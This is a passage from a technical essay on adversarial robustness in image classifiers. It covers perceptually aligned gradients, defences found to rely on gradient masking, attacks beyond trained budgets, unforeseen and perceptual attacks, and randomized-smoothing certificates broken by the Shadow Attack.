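Srinivas and colleagues measured how the gradients looked by comparing them with directions from a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. Its denoising steps estimate $\nabla \log p(x)$, the direction in which an image becomes more probable. Their similarity, measured by the LPIPS metric, rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined. They call networks before the peak weakly robust, those around it Bayes-aligned and those beyond it excessively robust. Adversarially trained networks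 showed the same rise and fall on ImageNet-64, which contains ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

They also tested the distinction between signal and distractor directly. They placed a letter "A" above or below every MNIST digit, so that the letter gave no information about the class. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

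The results fit the theory well, but the noise comparison is a weaker test than the theorem requires. On-manifold noise is concentrated in 128 directions, while off-manifold noise of the same size is spread over 2,944. For small noise, the score reacts equally to both when 4% of the gradient's squared length lies along the manifold, the share expected of a random direction. For half of it to lie there, the score would have to react nearly five times as strongly to on-manifold noise. The similarity metric also reveals little about classes. The main CIFAR-10 comparison summed the gradients for all ten classes and used a diffusion model without class information. A version with class information showed the same pattern. The metric may therefore mainly detect whether a gradient has the structure of an image, and no people judged the gradients.

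### From one gradient to a finished image

The equivalence theorem applies to infinitely small noise around a natural image, whereas an optimum may lie dozens of training budgets away. Srinivas and colleagues expect the result to extend to larger noise if the surface is not strongly curved. But even if every gradient points exactly along the surface, each straight step leaves a curved surface slightly, and these errors accumulate over many steps. For example, if the surface were a circle with an illustrative radius of 10, the 60 steps of length 0.5 used in the CIFAR-10 synthesis, each taken at right angles to the radius, would end about 0.7 outside the circle.

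A perfect classifier would not correct this drift. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla \log p(y \mid x) + \nabla \log p(x).$$

A classifier supplies only the first term on the right, so a search that maximizes a class score doesn't use the second. The second term points towards images that are more probable regardless of class, and would pull back an image that drifts away from them.

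The theory thus gives a good reason why the gradient at a photograph should look like part of a dog. It does not explain why gradients stay useful throughout a search that starts from a blurry patch and ends far from any photograph. The evidence that they do comes from experiments. Engstrom and colleagues, for example, found that training with a small budget changes a network's behaviour far beyond that budget.

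### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robustness leads to aligned gradients, aligned gradients might also lead to robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks to have aligned gradients without ever showing them a perturbed image. For an image $x$ with label $y$, they minimized

$$-\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_c \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla z_c(x),\, t_c(x)\big)\Big),$$

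where $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$ and $t_c(x)$ is a target direction. The cosine is 1 when the gradient points the same way as the target. The added term controls only the gradient's direction, so it does not work simply by making gradients small.

They tried several sources for the target directions. The simplest was one arbitrary training image per class, with the target pointing from $x$ towards that image. The most principled was a pair of diffusion models, one with class information and one without. They took the difference between the two models' denoising directions, which by Bayes' rule gives $\nabla \log p(y \mid x)$.

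They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. The table gives the accuracy of their ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Unaltered images | L2 budget 0.5 | L-infinity budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients aligned to one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients aligned to diffusion models | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
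| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

The aligned networks were nearly as robust as adversarially trained ones, and sometimes more robust. At an L2 budget of 1, twice the budget used to train the L2-trained network, alignment to diffusion models gave 30.4% accuracy under attack, compared with that network's 18.8%. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, alignment gave 66.0% at a budget of 0.5, compared with 46.0% for adversarial training. Increasing $\lambda$ made large targeted changes look more like the target class and also made the networks more robust.

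This is good evidence that the link runs in both directions, at least for networks trained in this way. The result for one image per class makes it harder to say what makes the networks robust. If a logit's gradient pointed at the same fixed image from every input, the logit would depend only on the distance to that image. It would change smoothly but have little to do with what a dog looks like. Some of the robustness may therefore come from smoothness that the targets impose, regardless of what the targets mean to people. Even if training for aligned gradients makes networks robust, a network may have acquired aligned gradients in some other way.

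### A defence with recognizable attacks

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) described a classifier that seemed to combine strong robustness with unusually clear optima, without adversarial training. It works in three stages.

1. The network receives four copies of the image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels on a side, all enlarged to the same size. Each copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels and small random changes to its contrast and colour.
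2. A simple linear classifier makes a prediction from each of many intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the last layer leaves most earlier layers still predicting the original class.
3. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts from each class's values the highest that any layer gave it. The final score for a class is its third-highest remaining value, so one fooled layer cannot decide the outcome.

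Under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, three such networks together kept 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. The best adversarially trained networks on a public leaderboard kept 74% and 43%.

When Fort and Lakshminarayanan took 400 gradient steps from plain grey, the optima were recognizable pictures. They showed four for every CIFAR-100 class so that readers could see they had not picked the best. The same procedure on a leading adversarially trained network gave only suggestive patterns. When they started from photographs and allowed changes of up to 128/255, the search added an edge that divided a pear into two apples, and it turned a white cloud into the snow on a mountain. They proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis" that a model whose adversarial attacks typically look interpretable to people will also be robust.

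Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the defense's apparent robustness was mostly due to gradient masking. This means that the network's gradients are little help in finding nearby adversarial examples, so gradient-based attacks miss them. The recognizable optima had seemed to be evidence against gradient masking, since a search that can produce a recognizable cat is evidently following useful gradients.

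Two diagnostic tests pointed to masking. When the researchers plotted the loss around an image, the network's random changes made the loss so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to work. They also retrained the last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found one only 60% of the time. They then built a stronger attack in stages, testing each stage on 100 images per data set.

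| Attack, L-infinity budget 8/255 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
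| Best result of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Removing CrossMax caused the largest drop on CIFAR-10. Adversarial examples for the simpler copy also fooled the full defence, which shows that CrossMax had been preventing the attack from finding them.

These are corrected figures. The first version of the evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that a bug had exaggerated the attack's success. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the 8/255 limit to changes from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change was about 31/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255. The researchers acknowledged the mistake, rewrote the attack and added results from a second group that had evaluated the defence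 independently.

Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence under properly bounded attacks. This is compatible with the 13.6% for the weaker version, and both are far below 48%. Fort's more interesting objection was that some successful attacks may not be errors. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience two images altered within the 8/255 limit and asked them to choose from a short list of classes. Most of the audience chose the same new classes as the network, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. If people change their classification too, it is odd to count the network's change as an error.

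The demonstration shows that this can happen, but two images are too few to show how often. CIFAR-100 images are tiny and often ambiguous, a short list makes it easier to agree with the network, and Fort does not report what the audience would have called the unaltered images. Some adversarial examples from the corrected attack contain visible features of the new class, such as a cat with dog-like changes, but others do not seem to. The original claim would hold only if people were misled by most of the images that lowered accuracy from 62% to 11%.

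Masked gradients can still produce good pictures because a long search with no tight limit can follow the broad slope of the loss surface. When Zhang and colleagues averaged over the randomness, the surface was smoother on a large scale but still had small spikes. The spikes partly cancel over hundreds of steps, but an attack confined to 8/255 has to search among them. The low-resolution copies probably help too. If the network shrinks an image by averaging blocks of pixels, the gradient through the small copy is the same for every pixel in a block, so it produces broad shapes instead of noise.

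### Recognizable images from ordinary networks

Work on CLIP supports this explanation. CLIP is a family of networks, originally from OpenAI, that turn images and captions into vectors in such a way that a picture and a fitting caption get similar ones. Small changes to an image fool CLIP easily, and a plain search for an image that matches a caption ends in noise. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, left the networks as they were and changed the search. They wrote the image as a sum of components at many resolutions,

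$$x = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_r U_r P_r\Big),$$

where $P_r$ is a small picture $r$ pixels on a side and $U_r$ enlarges it to 224 pixels. The sizes run from 1 to 224, and the tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the components at once.

It's easiest to see the effect by leaving out the tanh. If $g$ is the ordinary gradient for the pixels, a step of size $\alpha$ on the components changes the image by

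$$\alpha \sum_r U_r U_r^{\top} g.$$

Suppose $U_r$ enlarges a picture by repeating pixels. Then $U_r^{\top}$ sums the gradient over each block of pixels, and $U_r$ applies the sum to every pixel in the block. If the gradient is 1 at each of 16 pixels in a block, this component moves all of them 16 times as far as a plain pixel step would. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, the sum is zero and the component does not change. Broad shapes therefore grow faster than pixel-level noise. The search could still produce pure noise, because it also includes a full-resolution component, but it usually reaches a recognizable image first.

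Fort and Whitaker also shifted the image randomly by up to 56 pixels, added noise, and averaged over 32 variants and three CLIP networks at each step. After 100 steps they had recognizable pictures of an erupting volcano, Cambridge on a winter night and national flags. When they kept the shifts, noise and multiple networks but removed the components at different resolutions, the result had some structure but was not coherent, and plain pixel search gave the usual noise.

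Classifiers respond in the same way. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had already run a multi-resolution search against seven pretrained ImageNet classifiers at once. The search produced eight pictures that GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced, two AI systems that can describe images, both identified correctly.

The quality of the images varies between runs and captions, and the method works badly with some CLIP networks for no obvious reason. The search also tends to write the content of the caption into the picture as text, because CLIP recognizes written words, and Fort and Whitaker had to add a term to discourage this. But the successes show that the method can produce recognizable images from a network that isn't robust. Fort and Whitaker point out that both natural-looking pictures and noise can match a given vector, and that the search determines which of them one sees. An ordinary network evidently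 contains a good deal of information about how things look, even though it matches noise too.

This objection applies only partly to Santurkar and colleagues' results. They used a plain pixel search, which produces noise on ordinary networks, so the difference they found must come from the networks. In "Ensemble everything everywhere", a plain search did not rule out the objection, because the network's own first stage works much like the multi-resolution search.

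### How much robustness does a recognizable optimum imply?

Similar cases had come up before. In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) deleted random pixels from images, filled the gaps by matrix estimation, which reconstructs a picture's large-scale structure, and trained networks on the results. They reported 40.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at 8/255 for networks without adversarial training. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reproduced the original attack on one version of the defence and got 35%. Averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions lowered this to 15%. For a version that also had adversarial training, the same change lowered accuracy from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves alone.

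When they examined ME-Net's classifier without the deletion and filling, they found highly interpretable gradients. They also could not push its accuracy below 10%, which surprised them because it had been trained without attacks. So the gradients accompanied some real robustness, though far less than the defence appeared to have.

Tramèr and colleagues also studied a defence made of adversarially trained detectors, one per class. Its designers had shown that the detectors' optima were recognizable. Better attacks reduced the defence's accuracy from 55% to 37% in one configuration and from 30% to 11% in another. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that accuracy would fall much further, because the optima were recognizable, the defence was simple, and longer attacks did not lower accuracy any more. Tramèr and Carlini were later among the researchers who evaluated "Ensemble everything everywhere"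 and concluded that arguments from interpretability are "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness".

Accuracy stayed above zero in all of these cases, whereas standard networks fall to zero at the same budget. If a plain pixel search on a classifier gives recognizable images, the classifier is therefore probably more robust than a standard one. It is hard to say how much more, because the true accuracy under attack ranged from 11% to 37% in these examples, and the original evaluations had overstated it by 18 to 51 percentage points. Even this weak conclusion does not hold if the search uses multiple resolutions.

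The inference in the other direction is no more reliable. Srinivas and colleagues' excessively robust networks had gradients that looked wrong, and Nanda and colleagues found large differences in recognizability between two networks of similar robustness. Geirhos and colleagues showed how much the two properties could differ in principle. Besides the circuit that detects optimized images, they tried a method that needs no detector. They added units to one layer of a standard ResNet-50. These units stay at exactly zero for natural images and switch on only at very high activations. A search for an optimum drives activations well above the levels photographs reach, so it switches on the new units, which steer it to a picture the researchers have chosen. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical optima, and the network's accuracy on photographs did not change.

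Geirhos and colleagues did not test this network under attack. But a robust network could contain the same kind of units. If those units output zero for every image within the attack budget of a natural image, the network would still be robust, but its optima would show something unrelated to how it classifies natural images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to form hypotheses about a network, not to confirm them.

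## What do attacks find outside the trained or certified region?

The searches described so far were designed to produce a picture of a class. Attacks are designed to find mistakes, which makes them a better test of claims about every high-scoring input, since one real mistake refutes such a claim. But a successful attack does not always reveal a mistake, because a visible change may alter what the image shows and make the network's new answer correct.

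Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a frog until a robust network answers "deer". People who look at the result may see:

- a deer, in which case the network's answer is correct;
- a frog, in which case the network's concept of "deer" contains a frog;
- nothing they can name, in which case the concept contains an input that people would leave out.

When an attack on a picture of a frog changes the network's answer, the result counts against the concept only if the image still looks like a frog or no longer looks like anything a person can name. Success rates also include images that now look like the class the network names, so low accuracy under a large attack is weak evidence about the concept until someone has looked at the images. An attack that searches for changed answers also cannot report cases where the frog has become a deer but the network still answers "frog".

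### Budgets large enough to change the picture

On CIFAR-10, people cannot see most changes within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, while changes of 32/255 are obvious and often alter the class. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) studies budgets between these, mainly 16/255, where some attacked images look partly like another class and others look almost unchanged. The goal was a network that changes its answer if and only if people would change theirs, with no requirement for images that people cannot classify.

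Ordinary adversarial training makes no such distinction, and the table shows the resulting harm on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a widely used variant of adversarial training, and Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training is Addepalli and colleagues' method. The Square attack randomly changes square patches of the image, keeps the changes that help the attack, and uses no gradients.

| Training method and budget | Unaltered images | Gradient attack, 16/255 | Square attack, 16/255 |
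|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 8/255 | 81.1% | 15.8% | 26.5% |
| PGD training, 16/255 | 64.9% | 26.7% | 32.3% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.5% | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 75.3% | 10.1% | 18.9% |
| Oracle-Aligned, up to 16/255 | 80.2% | 22.7% | 31.2% |

Doubling the budget of PGD training improved accuracy under large attacks but reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 16 percentage points. Doubling the budget of TRADES training reduced accuracy in every case, including under attacks at the budget used in training.

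The Oracle-Aligned method trains normally up to 12/255 and then alternates between two kinds of example. For one kind, PGD makes a large change, and the network has to match a mixture of two of its own predictions,

$$\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha) f(x+\hat\delta),$$

where $f(x)$ is its prediction for the original image and $f(x+\hat\delta)$ its prediction after a change at least as large as the biggest used in training. The network may thus answer partly "deer" for an image that is turning into one. For the other kind, the attack pays a penalty for increasing the LPIPS distance from the original, so the image should keep its class, and the network must keep its answer.

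PGD is treated separately because a robust network's gradients are perceptually aligned, so a large PGD change tends to add features of the class the network now predicts. The gradient-free attacks Square and Ray-S instead find images that fool the network while still showing the original class. The gradients that make the optima recognizable therefore also make PGD poor at finding this kind of error, and an experimenter who uses only PGD will mostly see sensible predictions.

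These errors are common. Addepalli and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network classified 85.3% of unaltered images correctly, but 35.3% when the Square and Ray-S attacks could each change any value in an image by up to 16/255. The attacks therefore caused the network to misclassify half of the test images after it had classified them correctly, although the researchers judged that changes of this size leave the class visible. The CIFAR-10 synthesis searches could make much larger changes, averaging up to 138/255 per value.

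That reading rests on example images. Addepalli and colleagues considered human labels too expensive for training, so they used the type of attack instead. When training on PGD images, they used the network's own prediction in place of a person's, which assumes part of what we want to find out. If the network classifies an image as a deer for a bad reason, this training will not correct it.

They also found that the effect of a given budget depends on the image's contrast. In their examples, high-contrast images kept their class even under the largest changes, while low-contrast ones lost it much sooner. A faint grey shape on a grey background differs from it by only a few brightness steps, so an attack can erase the shape. Their method's advantage over the best earlier one was largest on high-contrast images, where a change in the classifier's answer is most likely to be a real error.

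### One MNIST network under other attacks

Researchers have probably tried more kinds of attack on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues than on any other robust network. Its training covered L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.3 gives an L2 norm of 0.3 × 28, or 8.4. Turning nine pixels from black to white gives an L2 norm of only 3, but an L-infinity norm of 1, well over the limit of 0.3. Training therefore covered some changes with a very large L2 norm but left out much smaller ones concentrated on a few pixels.

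Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, aimed at this gap. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the individual changes, and penalizing it favours changes to few pixels. For a target class $t$, their attack looks for an image $x$ near the original $x_0$ that minimizes

$$c \cdot h(x,t) + \beta\|x-x_0\|_1 + \|x-x_0\|_2^2,$$

where $h$ is large when the attacked network does not yet favour class $t$ and falls until the target leads by a chosen margin. They did not run the attack on the robust network itself. They made images that fooled three ordinary networks, then gave them to the robust one.

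The experiment used 1,000 test digits and counted any wrong answer as a success. With a small margin, the attack fooled the robust network 39.9% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the same attack without the L1 term. With a larger margin it succeeded 94.5% of the time, and the changes to an image added up to 34 on average, equal to turning 34 pixels from black to white. PGD needed a limit of 0.8 per pixel to reach 99.9%, and its changes added up to 270.

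Sharma and Chen judged the images by eye and did not survey people. In their published examples, the L1-based changes are much less conspicuous than PGD's. With PGD at large budgets, a 1 appeared to them to turn into a 3, but they were not sure, which shows how hard the outcomes can be to tell apart. For the more successful L1 attacks, a total of 34 pixels is enough to add or remove part of a stroke, so some of the new answers may have been reasonable.

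Longer attacks also find more errors. In *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, Qian and Wegman (2018) attacked the same network directly with an L2 limit of 3. Its accuracy was 91.7% when the attack could take up to 100 steps, 51.5% with 1,000 steps, 16.0% with 10,000 and 7.6% with a million. To make the network read one 0 as a 5, the attack found a change with an L2 norm of 4.4 after 1,000 steps and 2.1 after 10,000. Qian and Wegman suspect that adversarial training only made the errors at these distances harder to find, rather than removing them. The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy at an L2 limit of 1.5 fell from 13.9% after 100 steps to 9.4% after 1,000 and then barely changed.

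Qian and Wegman compared it with a network built so that changing the input by some distance changes each score by at most that distance. If the highest score leads the next by $g$, no change smaller than $g/2$ can alter the answer, because the attacker can at most lower the highest score and raise another by the size of the change. The average lead on MNIST was 2.8, and an image with that lead is guaranteed to keep its answer under any change smaller than 1.4. When attacks could change the input by up to 3, this network's accuracy was 20.1% after both 10,000 and a million steps. Qian and Wegman printed examples but had nobody label the attacked digits, and a limit of 3 may be large enough to turn some digits into others. That would be a harder way to explain the other network's fall from 51.5% to 16.0%, since the permitted distance stayed the same and only the search improved.

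Santurkar and colleagues synthesized recognizable images with a short search of 60 steps. We can't tell from those images what a search a hundred times longer would have found at the same distance.

A network can also fail on a combination of changes that it handles well separately. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) rotated MNIST digits by 20 degrees before making an L-infinity attack with the usual budget of 0.3. The Mądry network's accuracy was above 95% on digits that were only rotated, but the attack reduced it to 65%. When the researchers also flipped five random pixels per image, accuracy fell below 50%. The results were the same for an ordinary network that rounded every pixel to black or white, so adversarial training gave no visible advantage here. The paper shows example digits but doesn't test whether people can read them. Most of the network's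 mistakes are probably real errors, since few people would have trouble with a digit tilted by 20 degrees.

### Attacks that training did not anticipate

A developer who knows about rotations can include them in training. It is harder to prepare for changes that nobody has thought of yet. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), introduced a benchmark for this on ImageNet, with nineteen attacks, of which eight make up the main score. Each attack has the form

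$$x_{\text{adv}} = A(x, \delta),$$

where $A$ is a fixed kind of distortion and $\delta$ is a list of settings that PGD adjusts. The Snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness of individual snowflakes, and Wood overlays a pattern of rings like those in a tree trunk. Elastic warps the image, Glitch shifts the colours within horizontal bars, and Pixel makes parts of the image blocky. JPEG changes the image in the compressed form that a JPEG file stores. Gabor covers it with patterned noise and Kaleidoscope with coloured polygons. The limit applies to $\delta$, so the change in pixel values can be large.

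Unlike the MNIST studies, this one included a test of whether people could name the attacked images. Four people each chose a label for every image from a list, with an option for images too corrupted to recognize, and the majority answer counted. The table compares their accuracy with that of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially with an L2 budget of 5.

| Attack | Standard network | Robust network | People |
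|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 56.1% | 95.4% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 39.7% | 93.4% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 19.4% | 91.4% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.4% | 90.0% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 12.2% | 80.2% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.9% | 92.0% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 9.7% | 92.6% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 2.5% | 93.4% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.3% | 93.0% |

Robust training raised average accuracy over the eight attacks from 1.6% to 13.9%, even though the training included none of them. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 20 points. The gain supports the view that adversarial training with a small budget has effects well beyond that budget. But 13.9% is far below the roughly 91% that people achieved, and the robust network misclassified almost all of the Kaleidoscope images, which people could nearly always name.

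The comparison somewhat favors people. They chose from a list that always included the right answer, and they saw images from a subset of 200 classes, while the networks had to choose among all 1,000. In their account of the survey, Kaufmann and colleagues also don't name the network that the images were made to fool, so the robust network may have been tested on somewhat different images. Neither issue could plausibly explain a difference of 90 points.

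Most of the damage comes from optimizing the distortions. When the researchers applied the same distortions with random settings, the standard network scored 55.2% on average and the robust one 43.2%. The robust network handled random distortions worse than the standard one, as in the earlier result on fog, but handled optimized ones better.

A network can do comparatively well against these unforeseen attacks without any robustness to small, norm-bounded pixel changes. The top score on the benchmark, 27.7%, belonged to a large DINOv2 network trained on a very large set of unlabeled images, with no adversarial training. PGD with an L-infinity budget of 2/255 left this network at 16.7% accuracy, but two attacks from the AutoAttack suite together reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. Its higher benchmark score is not a fair comparison with a ResNet-50, which is much smaller.

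### Limiting what people can see instead of a norm

If the trouble is that norms are a bad measure of visible change, the obvious reply is to use a better measure. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the norm in adversarial training with LPIPS. This metric runs two images through a network, rescales the activations in each layer, and takes the distance between the resulting lists of numbers $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(\tilde x)$. Perceptual adversarial training then solves

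$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \; L(\theta, \tilde x, y).$$

The attack subtracts a penalty from the loss whenever the LPIPS distance exceeds the limit, because the set of permitted images has too complicated a shape for the simple projection used in PGD. The fast version used for training sometimes overshoots the limit. For testing, Laidlaw and colleagues used a slower version that adjusts the weight of the penalty to find a result within the limit.

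To test the metric, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people about 2,800 pairs of images, each a photograph and an attacked version of it. People saw each image for one second and then decided whether the two were the same. The average LPIPS distance for a type of attack correlated closely with how often people noticed a difference (r = 0.94). People weren't asked to name the class, but if they can hardly tell an attacked photograph from the original, it still shows the same thing.

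They then trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against five attacks: L2, L-infinity, JPEG, warping and recolouring. An image counted as correct only if the network still classified it correctly under all five.

| Training | Unaltered images | L-infinity | L2 | Warping | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% |
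| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 32.5% |

Perceptual training gave the best result against the five attacks together, although the network had trained on none of them. Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation is that attacks people notice at the same rate have very different L2 and L-infinity sizes, so a norm limit would have to be enormous to include them all. The same attacks have similar LPIPS distances, so one moderate LPIPS limit covers them.

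But the same network's accuracy fell to 2.4% under Laidlaw and colleagues' own strongest perceptual attack, whose limit they had chosen so that its changes would be about as noticeable as those of the other five attacks. Perceptual training therefore made the network much harder to fool with those five attacks but gave it almost no protection against an attack designed for the same kind of limit used in training. Because the changes are subtle, nearly all the misclassified photographs must still show their original class.

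Kaufmann and colleagues later tested perceptual training on their benchmark, again with 100 classes. The perceptually trained network classified 26.2% of attacked images correctly, compared with 25.0% for the best network with L2 training (their main text gives 22.6% for the L2 network). The large advantage that Laidlaw and colleagues found mostly disappeared when both the attacks and the rival network changed. The L2 network had trained with a budget of 4800/255, or about 19, nearly half the 40 that Santurkar and colleagues used for ImageNet synthesis, and it still classified 71.6% of unaltered photographs correctly. Training can evidently use budgets well above 3, at least with a hundred classes, but the network still misclassified three quarters of the attacked images.

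Mixing the training photographs with other patterns also raised an adversarially trained network's benchmark score on CIFAR-10 from 41.4% to 47.4%. A method that learns its own training noise from several norms reached 51.1%. These scores are still well below human performance, but they show that training on a wider range of changes partly protects a network against attacks outside that range.

### Attacks without a limit on distance

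A perceptual limit still keeps the search close to a natural image. An unrestricted attack may use any image that the network classifies differently from people. For instance, it can put a conspicuous sticker on an object, because the sticker does not change what the object is.

An attack can also work without an original photograph by using a generative model, which turns a list of numbers, often together with a class label, into an image. The attacker has the generator make images of cats, for example, and searches through its inputs for one that the classifier labels as something else. Such images can lie anywhere in the space of possible pictures, so these attacks come closest to testing the claim about all high-scoring inputs. However, if the generator makes a poor cat that looks like a fox, and the classifier labels it "fox", the attack will record a success although the classifier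 was right. These searches tend to find the generator's mistakes as well as the classifier's, so people must check the results.

Kaufmann and colleagues left attacks that use generative models out of their benchmark because such attacks are often unstable and hard to limit in strength. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) raised another objection in *Breaking certified defenses*, writing that no generative adversarial network, then the leading kind of image generator, could represent the full variety of ImageNet. That objection is much weaker now because image generators have improved greatly. The attack by Ghiasi and colleagues uses no generator and targets networks with a mathematical guarantee.

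### What a certificate proves

The evidence that the networks discussed so far are robust comes only from testing them against attacks. A certified classifier also comes with a proof, for an individual image, that no change below a certain size can alter the predicted class. The usual way to get such a proof for large networks is randomized smoothing.

1. Make many copies of the image $x$ and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value.
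2. Let an ordinary network classify each noisy copy.
3. Answer with the most common class, or decline to answer if the vote is too close.
4. From the votes, estimate the probability $p_A$ of the winning class and $p_B$ of the runner-up, and compute the certified radius.

The L2 radius, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give it in a paper on certificates and security, is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

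where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. To allow for sampling error, the program uses a cautious low estimate of $p_A$ and a cautious high one of $p_B$.

The formula follows from asking how much a change $\delta$ could hurt. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The worst case for the winning class is that its region ends at a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with the cloud moving straight out of the region. Its probability then drops to

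$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

and for any other shape it drops by less. In the same way, the runner-up can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. The winner stays ahead as long as $\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ is greater than $\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma$, and solving for $\|\delta\|_2$ gives the radius.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. The search for an ImageNet optimum is allowed to move 40, 34 times as far. More noise extends the radius, but Ghiasi and colleagues put the largest possible radius at 4σ, when all the noisy copies agree, so a radius of 40 would need a σ of at least 10. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so noise of that size would obscure any photograph.

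For a natural image that the classifier labels correctly, a certificate proves that every image within the radius also gets the right label, including those that no attack has tried. No number of successful searches could prove this. The changes within the radius are usually too small to alter what people see. The certificate therefore proves the claim about inputs near natural ones for one image and a small distance, but the proof does not extend to the optima.

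One could also compute a certificate for an optimum itself. This would prove that the classifier gives the same answer for all images close to it, but not that the answer is right.

### Wrong answers with valid certificates

Ghiasi and colleagues showed how little a certificate guarantees about the label. Their Shadow Attack alters a photograph so that it keeps its appearance, gets a wrong label and also receives a large certified radius. For a wrong class $\bar y$, it searches for the change $\delta$ that minimizes

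$$L(x+\delta, \bar y) + \lambda_c C(\delta) + \lambda_{tv} TV(\delta) + \lambda_s D(\delta).$$

The loss $L$ is an average over hundreds of noisy copies of the altered image, so the attack searches for an alteration that gives nearly all of them the wrong label. It limits the alteration with three penalties instead of a norm. $C$ discourages changes in the overall level of each colour, $TV$ discourages differences between neighbouring pixels, and $D$ discourages changing red, green and blue by different amounts. The changes that remain lightly penalized are smooth patterns of lighter and darker areas, rather like shadows. Such a pattern can be large in the L2 norm without being conspicuous. For instance, changing every value of a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph by 5/255 gives an L2 norm of about 7.6.

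The attack found a misclassified version of every test image on which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. When the researchers forced the three colour channels to change together, the attack still succeeded for 98.5% of images. The table gives the average certified radii.

| Data set | Noise σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
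| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

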